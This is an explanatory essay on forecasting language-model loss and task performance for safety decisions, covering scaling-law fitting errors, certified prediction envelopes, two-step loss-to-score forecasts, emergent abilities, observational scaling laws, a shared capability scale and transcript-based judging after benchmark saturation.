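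The refit predicts a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla, only 0.157 above the floor. If the true loss were 1% lower, the error would be about 0.020 nats, or nearly 13% of the distance to the floor. On the refit's curve, a developer would need about 2.1 times the compute to lower the loss that much. A 1% error corresponds to only 1.2 times the compute for the billion-parameter model in the table, but about 7 times for the trillion-parameter model. A 4% error would correspond to about 50 times the compute at Chinchilla's scale. For the trillion-parameter model, it would put the loss below the estimated floor, which the curve doesn't reach with any amount of compute.

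At Chinchilla's scale, a 0.2% error like Delphi's would be equivalent to only about 15% more compute, while the 0.053-nat gap between the original constants and the refit is equivalent to a tenfold difference. Anyone who uses compute as a stand-in for capability, as the EU AI Act does, should want to know the error expressed as compute. Expressing it this way also shows that the dangerous error is a forecast of loss that is too high, because the model is then better than the developer expected.

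### Curves that fit equally well

Besiroglu and colleagues blamed faulty fitting for the disagreement over Chinchilla. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) suggests that careful fitting may not settle such disagreements, because several very different curves can be consistent with the same ladder of smaller training runs.

Mlodozeniec and Frei demonstrated this on synthetic data. In their true curve, loss falls steeply up to about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and less steeply after that. They took ten points from the curve, between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and added 2% random noise. Then they fitted a version of the equation with a floor and a single compute term. Two of the resulting curves had a fitting loss within 1% of the best possible, so the ten points gave almost no reason to prefer either. At 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, 300 times the largest compute in the data,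 the curves differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The data were designed to be ambiguous, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

They also tried four real ladders, from Apple, DeepMind, Meta and the Delphi project, with 81 to 149 runs each. They ran the standard procedure on each ladder from 3,125 starting points, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. Finally, they compared the two curves that gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. Between these two curves, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed 14-fold on one ladder and up to 146-fold on another. Better fitting would remove some of this spread, because the standard procedure's fitting losses were between 2% and 180% above the minimum. The gaps would also look less alarming if measured as differences in loss, in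 nats. But someone who fits the curve only once can't tell that the spread exists.

Delphi's ladder is one of the four, even though the team's error was only 0.2%. Both results can hold because a forecaster can choose one curve from a wide range and turn out to be right. The finished run showed that the Delphi forecast was accurate, but the accuracy of the next forecast won't be known until its own run is finished.

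### What a prediction envelope leaves out

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose replacing the single forecast with a certified prediction envelope. This range provably contains the prediction of every curve whose constants stay within stated limits and whose fitting loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best.

To find the envelope, a program divides the possible constants into boxes, each with a range for every constant. The equation is first rewritten so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss for every run in the ladder. Setting every constant to the bottom or top of its range then gives the lowest or highest loss that the box's curves can predict for each run. If a run's measured loss was 2.5 and the curves in a box all predict between 2.6 and 2.8, they all miss by at least 0.1. Combining these minimum misses across runs gives a lower limit on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.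 If that limit is too high, the program discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the check on each half. To find the top of the envelope at some larger scale, the program works down from the highest remaining prediction until it reaches a box whose curves all fit well enough. It finds the bottom by working up from the lowest remaining prediction.

Computing each edge of the envelope at a given scale took less than a minute with three constants. With the five constants of Chinchilla's equation, reaching a tight enough tolerance required more compute than the researchers had available. They therefore used an ordinary search on the real ladders, and the true ranges are at least as wide as the ones it found.

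The certificate covers only curves that follow the chosen equation. In the made-up example, the envelope at 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP runs from 0.120 to 0.239. Mlodozeniec and Frei's formula for the true curve gives about 0.045 at that scale, far below the envelope. The true curve has no floor, but the fit seems to have represented the bend in the data as the approach to one, so every curve that passed the test was too high at that scale. A developer who planned for the best model the envelope allowed would still have underestimated the real one.

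The choice of equation can matter on real data as well. *Skaling* (2026) adds a constant that lets the size and text terms interact. Its errors in far extrapolation were almost the same as those of Chinchilla's equation on one full set of runs, but about a sixth as large on an L-shaped selection from that set. A cautious forecaster could fit several equations and report the widest range, though that still wouldn't cover an equation nobody had thought of.

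The envelope also doesn't account for random variation between training runs. Each point on a ladder usually comes from one run, and repeating it with a different random seed would give a slightly different loss and perhaps a different envelope. The 1% tolerance isn't a probability either, so the envelope can't serve as the kind of upper bound that a safety margin needs. It is probably most useful as a warning. If the envelope is wide, the ladder doesn't determine the forecast, and the developer needs more or larger runs before relying on it.

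### What a loss forecast says about danger

The developer with the 60% hacking threshold might predict its next model's loss to within 0.2% and still have little idea whether the model will cross the threshold, because predicting task performance from loss is a separate step with its own errors.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that a clean overall trend can hide differences between kinds of text. Suppose one token in a thousand of the test text comes from code that attacks software, and the model's loss on those tokens falls by a full nat. The model now gives the correct token 2.7 times the probability it did before, but its overall loss falls by only 0.001 nats. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that is a 0.05% change, a quarter the size of a 0.2% forecast error, so this large improvement could easily go unnoticed even with a forecast as good as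 Delphi's.

Post-training adds to the difficulty, because the forecast is for the model before that stage. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found that bits-per-byte, which is loss measured per byte of text, followed scale much less cleanly in post-trained families than in Delphi's ladder. In V&V 40's terms, a record of accurate loss predictions has limited applicability to a decision about a post-trained model with tools.

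A loss forecast does help when a developer keeps its data and post-training unchanged and the new model's predicted loss is no lower than that of a model it has already tested. Because of the link between loss and capabilities that Lourie and colleagues built on, the old test results are then some evidence about the new model, though weaker if users have found better tools since those tests.

Developers can also use the forecast to spot surprises during training. If the loss is well above the forecast, something has probably gone wrong with the run. If it is well below, the developer should first check that the test text hasn't leaked into the training data. If it hasn't, the model is better than planned. For the trillion-parameter model, a final loss 1% below the forecast would be equivalent to using seven times the compute, according to the refit's constants. The developer should then retest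 the model's hacking ability before relying on any forecast that assumed the original amount of compute.

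## Predicting a particular task from loss or compute

Most forecasters predict a new model's task score in two steps. They first predict its loss from training compute, or from model size and the amount of training text. They then predict the task score from that loss, using a curve fitted to models for which they have measured loss and score.

The loss is often a task loss, measured only on the correct answers to the task's own questions, rather than an average over general text. The second curve is usually S-shaped, because a weak model scores no better than guessing and a strong one can't score above 100%. An invented example for a test with four options per question is:

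score = 25 + 75/(1 + *e*<sup>5(*L* − 1)</sup>)

At a task loss *L* of 1.0 the score is 62.5%, and at 0.9 it is about 72%, so an error of 0.1 in the first step changes the result of the second by more than 9 points. At losses of 2.4 and 1.8, however, the scores are 25.1% and 26.3%, and neither could be distinguished from guessing on a test of a few hundred questions. If all the small models are in this flat range, their scores contain almost no information about where scores start to rise.

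### What developers have predicted

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion. Training the 16 small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones. On four of eight multiple-choice tests, the forecasts were within 2 points for both models, and the average error across all eight was about 4 points. The largest errors were on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, where both forecasts were about 17% below the actual scores. Underestimates are dangerous in a safety forecast because the model turns out to be more capable than expected.

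Bhagia and colleagues looked at how much a small model's task loss fluctuated near the end of its training. Tests with more fluctuation tended to have larger forecast errors, so a forecaster can get some warning before the large run of which tests will be predicted poorly.

Meta used the two-step method before training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It fitted the first step to runs of up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a factor of 3,800. For the second step it added its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small runs and so covered more of the curve. The forecast for ARC-Challenge was slightly too low. Meta describes the forecast as quite accurate, but shows the result for only that benchmark.

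OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding ability directly from compute, without using the loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it predicted the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered the predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group and says that the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

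The method works only for problems that every model used in the fit solves at least once in many attempts, since nobody can estimate a pass rate from zero successes, but safety forecasters often care most about the problems that small models never solve.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that it is generally better to predict scores directly from compute, because the two-step method compounds the errors of its steps. Their equation is −log *Q* = *A*/*C*<sup>α</sup>, where *Q* is the accuracy after a correction for guessing and *C* is the training compute. Across 12 benchmarks, its predictions were off by 2 points on average and by 5.6 points at worst, on school mathematics problems.

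Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy in one step from model size and the amount of training text, their average errors exceeded 30 points. But they extrapolated much further. Their larger target used about 200 times the compute of their largest ladder model, while Krajewski and colleagues predicted models with up to 6.7 times the compute of their fitted runs. The equations also differed, so it is still unclear which approach is better for long extrapolations. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested a direct law retrospectively on a model with 12 billion parameters. The forecasts were useful only if some of the fitted models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute.

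### Fifty correct steps in a row

Multiple-choice questions need one right answer each, whereas breaking into a computer system may take dozens of correct actions. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then the step accuracy raised to the 50th power:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
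|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

A forecast of 98% accuracy per step when the truth is 99% looks excellent, but over 50 steps it gives a success rate of 36% instead of 61%. The developer with the 60% hacking threshold has a central estimate of 50%. If all of its hacking tasks had this form, the estimate would correspond to a per-step accuracy of 98.6% and the threshold to 99.0%, so the 10-point margin in the score would be less than half a point in per-step accuracy.

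The calculation also shows how a good loss forecast can produce a bad task forecast. If each step is a single token, the chance of success on a 50-step task is *e*<sup>−50*L*</sup>, where *L* is the average loss per step. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of this formula, taken from earlier work by Schaeffer and others. The Delphi team's forecasts of loss on general text were off by 0.018 nats on average. The same error on every step would make the predicted success rate wrong by a factor of about 2.5 (*e*<sup>0.9</sup>).

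On real tasks, a model with tools can usually recover from some mistakes, because it can notice a failed command and try another. The mistakes may also cluster, so that a model completes some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The benchmark score then rises less steeply than in the table. But the forecaster has to know how often the model recovers and how its mistakes cluster, and both could change from one model to the next.

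### Why the wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice tests have only one step, and yet their scores are also hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the calculation of the score. They used five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a family's results followed training compute, on a scale where 1 means that every increase in compute came with a better result. The table gives the share of ARC-Challenge questions with a correlation above 0.75 at each stage:

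| Stage of the calculation | Share of questions that follow compute closely |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the probability of the correct answer | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | The same |
| Probability of the correct answer relative to the other listed answers | About 40% |
| Accuracy (1 if the correct answer has the highest probability, otherwise 0) | Lower still |

The second stage does not reduce predictability, because taking a logarithm keeps the models in the same order. Most of the reduction comes at the third stage, where the wrong answers first enter the calculation. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40%. It gets the question right if it gives the three wrong answers 20% each, but wrong if it gives one of them 50% and the others 5% each. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that loss would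 not be enough to predict the score.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these differences don't average out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another can change the score without anything to cancel the change. They also found that the probabilities of the correct and wrong answers usually rise together with compute. For a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Forecasting the probability of each wrong answer on each question might help, but they leave open whether anyone can do it accurately.

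The mechanism applies to tests with a fixed list of answers, which hacking tasks lack. Something similar may still happen whenever a model has to choose between a command that works and a plausible one that doesn't. The loss on the working command alone would not show how close the two commands were in probability.

### How many tasks follow a curve

In tightly controlled experiments, the relationship between loss and task score can be very regular. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), scores on each task followed a single curve as a function of loss on held-out text, regardless of training strategy. However, the models had only 14 million to 600 million parameters.

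Forecasts are less consistently accurate across larger collections of models and tasks. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and predicted the larger ones' error rates. For their largest model trained on the RedPajama dataset, the forecast of the average error rate over 17 tasks was within 0.05% of the true value, but the forecasts for four individual tasks were off by 5% to 26%. With another training dataset, the forecast of the average was within 3%, but the forecast for one task was off by 82%.

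A forecast of average performance can be accurate because the errors on individual tasks cancel. If the forecasts for 17 tasks each miss by about 10 points, independently, their average will miss by about 2.4 points (10/√17). A capability threshold usually concerns one kind of ability, so the developer doesn't get this benefit. The error in the average also rose from 0.05% to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the largest model out of the fit for the second step.

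Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had chosen their 17. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) closely fitted a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. Gadre and colleagues had kept only tasks on which a small model already scored at least 10 points above chance. This was a reasonable way to avoid measuring noise, but it also excluded abilities that small models lack.

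A forecaster may still be able to predict a task that improves along an S-shaped curve, so the 39% shouldn't be taken as a general success rate. The sensitivity to small changes is arguably more worrying. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on web text, models trained on one dataset seemed to do better on a question-answering test than models with the same loss trained on another. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. When they compared the same tests across two studies, scores on one test of common sense followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. A developer therefore can't use another laboratory's curve, even for the same benchmark.

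A more flexible method may do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a small neural network, NeuNeu, trained to forecast the rest of a model's training from its first 20%. It uses the model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens, without assuming a curve shape. Over 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. The researchers gave the S-shaped curves the true future loss, so the 3.56 points come entirely from the second step of the two-step method. The curves' errors were about four times as large on model families not used for fitting as on new runs of familiar models.

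NeuNeu's error of 1.99 points is less impressive when the scores barely vary. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, always guessing the average score of the training models would have given an error of only 3.9 points, compared with NeuNeu's 2.0. All 66 tasks are multiple choice, so the result may not extend to tasks in which a model has to write code or carry out an attack. NeuNeu's forecasts also come too late to inform the decision to start the large run.

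### How far the tests reach

Most of these forecasts were for models well below the size of those that safety teams worry about:

| Forecast | Compute of the predicted model (FLOP) | Multiple of the most compute used in a fitted run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | 5.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | About 24 | Average over 17 tasks within 3%, single tasks off by up to 82% |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 6.7 | Average miss of 2 points on 12 tasks |
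| Bhagia and colleagues | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 200 | Average miss of about 4 points on 8 tasks |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,800 (first step only) | Slightly too low on one task |

The trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples would use about 250 times as much compute as the largest model whose performance Bhagia and colleagues predicted. The largest ordinary language model used to test NeuNeu had 12 billion parameters. Llama 3 and GPT-4 were at or near the frontier when trained, but their developers chose which forecasts to publish. Checking forecasts against later frontier models is a separate and more demanding test.

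Most of this evidence does not cover post-training. Gadre and colleagues leave its effect as an open question, and Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores for target models that had not yet been through the last stage of pretraining. A developer could in principle put its ladder models through the same post-training as the large one, but very small models may learn little from it, which would again leave no trend to extrapolate.

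### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models show no sign of it and larger ones have it. Wei and colleagues documented such abilities in 2022, which started a long dispute about whether the abilities really appear suddenly. If they do, a developer could test a series of increasingly large models, find no sign of a dangerous skill, and then train a still larger model that has it.

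In 2023, Schaeffer and others replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. On the 50-step task, counting only completed tasks would make an ability seem to appear suddenly, even if the number of correct steps had been rising steadily. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 78% chance of scoring zero in 50 attempts.

This reply explains a good deal, but not everything. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues found in 2024 that some abilities become predictable only after the pretraining loss falls below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probability of each answer, but it did not restore the lost connection with compute.

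Some trends even reverse. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a task called Hindsight Neglect on which earlier models got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a low score with some confidence.

The dispute matters less to a safety forecaster than it might seem, because the developer defines its threshold by completed tasks, and those still jump even if a smooth trend underlies every jump. But if the critics are right, the forecaster could look for early signs of improvement in the underlying trend.

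### From a smooth metric back to completed tasks

If the developer tracks the share of correct steps, as the critics advise, it gets a measure that rises smoothly and is easy to extrapolate. But to decide about safeguards, it still has to convert that share into a rate of completed attacks. This conversion is the second step of the two-step method, and it is just as sensitive to small errors here.

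Even a perfect forecast of a metric built from completed tasks can leave the average pass rate uncertain. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast was for the average logarithm of the pass rate. If one model solves two problems 1% and 90% of the time, and another solves each about 9.5% of the time, their average logarithms are the same, but their average pass rates are 45.5% and 9.5%.

The score for completing a task alone on the first attempt is not ideal either, because an attacker may be able to retry and can also help the model. If a model completes an attack 8% of the time, it has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Forecasters may be able to account for retries: Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to repeated attempts on coding problems, and its predictions were off by 2.8 points on average. Help can also make a large difference. At 98% accuracy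 per step, a model completes the 50-step task 36% of the time, or about 74% if a skilled person can repair one mistake per attempt. The developer should therefore decide what help and how many attempts its threshold assumes before choosing a metric.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) propose a newer kind of smooth substitute in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a model an expert's solution and measure, at each token, how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain it was. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the important steps highly. They combined 80 such measurements to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text. In a separate test, the measurements roughly halved the error of forecasts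 that extrapolated a training run over an 18-fold range of compute.

This approach is promising for abilities that are expensive to test, because the model only has to read a solution. But a developer can't determine from a correct ranking of 18 models which of them would exceed 60% on the hacking tasks. A model might also solve a task differently from the expert, and its low agreement with the expert would then understate its ability. A rise in such a metric could be a good reason to run the full test sooner, but a low value would be weak evidence that the model is safe. To convert the metric into a predicted task score, a developer needs models with known results on the same task, and it may have only a few of its own. Some forecasters therefore pool the published scores of many developers' models.

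## Predicting a new model from models that already exist

A forecaster who pools the scores of many developers' models gets far more data than a single ladder provides, but can no longer rely on training compute to show which models should be stronger. Phi-2, for instance, scored 58% on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, after about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of training. Falcon-40B scored 57% after more than ten times as much. (Phi-2's developer trained it partly on text written by other models, and the figure leaves out the compute that went into writing that text.)

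In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compare models by their benchmark scores instead of their compute. They call the resulting equation an observational scaling law because the forecaster fits it to models that other people have already trained.

### From eight scores to three components

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A family is a set of models that one developer trained by similar methods at different sizes. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the eight scores contain much of the same information.

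Principal component analysis is a standard way of removing this overlap. It finds the weighted sum of the scores, or component, that varies most between models, then a second component, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first as general capability. The second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

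The method then consists of three equations for a model *m* from a family *f*:

- *S<sub>m</sub>* = γ*B<sub>m</sub>*
- *S<sub>m</sub>* ≈ θ<sub>f</sub> log *C<sub>m</sub>* + ν<sub>f</sub>
- *Y<sub>m</sub>* ≈ σ(β · *S<sub>m</sub>* + α), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

In the first equation, *B<sub>m</sub>* is the model's list of benchmark scores, γ holds the weights, and *S<sub>m</sub>* is the resulting set of three components. The second equation is a straight line relating the components to training compute *C<sub>m</sub>*, with constants θ<sub>f</sub> and ν<sub>f</sub> that describe how efficiently the model family turns compute into capability. For the first component, this line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family. The third equation maps the components to *Y<sub>m</sub>*, the score on a harder task, along an S-shaped curve.

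The main assumption is that α and β in the third equation are the same for every family. Two models with the same components should therefore do equally well on the harder task, even if one took ten times the compute to train.

### Testing the law on stronger models

For most of their tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to the 47 models that used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the performance of the other 30. The tasks included some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were more accurate than those based on compute or model size. Ruan and colleagues published their equations in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most predictions were accurate, but those for school mathematics without step-by-step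 reasoning were somewhat inaccurate.

Their best-known result is about agents, which are models that use tools and act over many rounds. They fitted the law to the scores of instruction-tuned models on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, leaving out the best 10% of models on each. The law then closely predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard, although the models used for the fit had scored at least 10 points lower.

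The published law for AgentBench can be written in terms of the original benchmarks, with each score between 0 and 1:

*x* = 2.34 MMLU + 0.82 ARC-Challenge + 0.32 HellaSwag + 0.54 Winogrande + 0.60 TruthfulQA − 0.42 GSM8K + 2.63 HumanEval − 6.37

The predicted score is 0.01 + 0.99σ(*x*). GPT-4 scored 0.864 on MMLU and 0.872 on HumanEval. With its other scores and an assumed score of 0.90 on GSM8K, *x* is −0.51 and the prediction is 0.38. If GPT-4 had scored 0.50 on HumanEval, the prediction would have been 0.19, so the law depends heavily on programming ability.

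The claim about GPT-4 rests on very few predictions. When Ruan and colleagues extrapolated further, leaving out the best 20% of models on AgentBench instead of 10%, the law somewhat underestimated the stronger models, which is the dangerous kind of error.

Benchmark contamination can also cause errors, because a model that saw the test questions during training scores higher than its ability warrants. If many of the fitted models are contaminated, their benchmark scores will be high compared with their agent scores, and the law's prediction will be too low for a new model that never saw the questions. If only the new model is contaminated, the prediction will be too high. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for contamination. They also took most of GPT-4's benchmark scores from OpenAI's documents, because they couldn't run all the standard tests on it.

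### What the components measure

The weight on GSM8K in the AgentBench law is negative, so the law predicts a lower score for a model that improves only at school mathematics. In the law for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight, 34.27, is on XWinograd, a multilingual test of working out what a pronoun refers to, while the weight on Winogrande, a similar test in English, is −7.96. These weights fit because the benchmark scores are correlated, not because they reflect how models subtract, and they may stop fitting if a new kind of training changes the correlations.

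Kearns (2025) makes a more general version of this objection in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns argues that the main component largely stands in for model size, and that the method ignores measurement error, such as wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key. The components therefore fit the chosen benchmarks too closely. He proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences a set of capabilities, and those capabilities influence its benchmark scores with some error. He reports that it predicts benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than observational scaling laws do.

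The components probably measure more than size, since they predicted the stronger models better than size did. But Kearns's objection is a good reason not to treat a component labelled "reasoning" as a measurement of reasoning. The 97% figure describes only the variation in eight benchmarks that the researchers chose, none of which tests hacking or laboratory biology. A model could be unusually good at either without its components showing it.

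### A model that nobody has trained

To use the third equation, a forecaster needs the new model's components, which are calculated from its benchmark scores. This suits a developer who wants to estimate the result of an expensive biology study on a finished model. The method works for GPT-4 because it doesn't require knowing the model's training compute. In July 2024, Ruan and colleagues revised their paper to emphasise that its predictions start from benchmark scores, not compute.

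An untrained model has no benchmark scores, so the forecaster must predict the components before predicting the task. The forecaster can use the second equation for this, but its constants apply to only one model family, and estimating them requires several models trained by the same methods. When Ruan and colleagues forecast from compute within single families, they usually needed at least five models for an accurate forecast, and even then the results depended heavily on the setup. Each of the two families they tested gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

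An error in the predicted components can change the final forecast considerably. Ruan and colleagues express a model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. By their published fit, GPT-4's predicted AgentBench score of 0.38 corresponds to roughly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and three times that compute corresponds to a score of 0.50. If a developer planned a model of about GPT-4's level but underestimated the efficiency of its new training methods by a factor of three, its forecast would be 0.12 too low.

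The developer with the 60% hacking threshold might still find the method useful once training has begun. It could run cheap benchmarks on a partly trained model, convert the results into an estimated hacking score, and use the estimate to decide when to run the full test. To fit the conversion, it would need hacking scores for a range of other models. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 models could replace the full 47 in one set of tests, provided the forecaster chose families that differed in strength and specialty. Random selections did much worse, even with 16 or more models.

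Testing twelve models is manageable for a hacking benchmark that runs automatically, but for the biology study it would mean twelve studies with human novices. Most of the models must also be able to do some of the task. On three newer and harder benchmarks, Ruan and colleagues had to adjust which models they fitted so that enough of them scored above chance. If only the newest models can do any of a dangerous task, there is very little data for the fit, however many models are tested.

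### One scale for all models

Ruan and colleagues needed a nearly complete table of scores, but developers rarely test new models on the same benchmarks as old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simpler equation that works with an incomplete table:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*))

Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m*, not its compute. *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α<sub>b</sub> is how steeply scores on it rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

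Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would change none of the predictions, so the researchers set the difficulty of Winogrande to 0 and its slope to 1 to fix the scale. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, in its strongest setting, 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, the equation predicts a score of 6% for GPT-4 and 61% for GPT-5.

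Epoch AI, a research organisation where several of the researchers work, uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It keeps adding new scores and rescales the results, so the numbers in the index are larger than these.

Ho and colleagues used a single capability score to estimate the length of tasks that an AI agent can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also project the capabilities of successive models into the future, which is a separate forecast that needs its own test.

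Ho and colleagues point out that a single number can't fully describe a model, and some of their prediction errors illustrate this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise their models for different things.

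For a safety team, the errors may matter more than the score. Suppose a hacking benchmark has a slope of 3 and a difficulty equal to the new model's general capability, so the predicted score is 50%. If the developer has trained the model heavily on computer security, its hacking capability might be 0.2 units higher than its general capability, and its true score would be about 65%, above the 60% threshold. On the general scale, 0.2 units is a small difference, roughly the spread of the ten best models in the study. If hacking were one benchmark among dozens, the training would hardly change the general score.

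Ho and colleagues also think their scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most of the scores therefore come from the flat lower part of the curve. If so, future models will do better on those benchmarks than the equation predicts.

### Comparing correct answers

Both methods need benchmarks on which models still score differently. GPT-4 already scored 96% on ARC-Challenge and 95% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, so these benchmarks can barely distinguish stronger models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, examines whether transcripts can help. A transcript is the full record of a model's work on a task, including its reasoning, messages and tool use.

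The researchers grouped models by the half-year in which they were released. To predict the models of one half-year, they used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. They counted a question as saturated if the three strongest references all answered it correctly. They used the remaining questions to measure each model's true capability, on a scale much like that of Ho and colleagues.

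A judge, itself one of the three strongest references, then saw a saturated question with two correct transcripts and had to say which came from the more capable model. It made each comparison twice, with the transcripts in both orders. The researchers converted the verdicts into a difference in capability:

difference = ln((*w* + 1)/(*n* − *w* + 1))/*k*

The judge preferred the new model in *w* of *n* comparisons with a reference, and *k* measures how sensitive the judge is to real differences. The researchers estimated *k* by having the judge compare the references with each other. If the judge prefers the new model in 74 of 100 comparisons and *k* is 2, the new model is about half a unit more capable than that reference. The final estimate is a weighted average over all the references and benchmarks, pulled slightly towards the references' mean.

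Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the references. In cybersecurity the figures were 0.26 and 1.39. The estimates also beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, although the judge couldn't see their reasoning text. However, the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that models haven't improved in half a year. Weaker models could also still fail some of the "saturated" questions. When the researchers kept only questions that every model in the comparison had solved, the judge's error rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's, and in science it was higher than the baseline's.

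The judge is also easy to mislead. On one physics question, it preferred the longer answer, whichever answer came first, because that answer included a derivation, but it missed a mistake in the derivation. A capable model that gives short answers could therefore look weaker than it is.

The method failed badly on mathematics in early 2025, when reasoning models first appeared among the new models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which none of the reference models from late 2024 did. The judge underestimated the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With a slope of 1, an estimated 10% chance of solving a problem would really have been between 48% and 69%. The estimates for the three new models without this kind of reasoning were fairly accurate.

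Hiding the reasoning text from the judge roughly halved the error, though with only five models that could be chance. The researchers conclude that the new training had changed how a model's writing relates to its capability. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to explain the failure, since in the later periods the judge's error didn't grow with the capability gap between new models and the references. The error was larger when the references were older. For the science questions of early 2026, it was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year and 10.39 with references from 2023.

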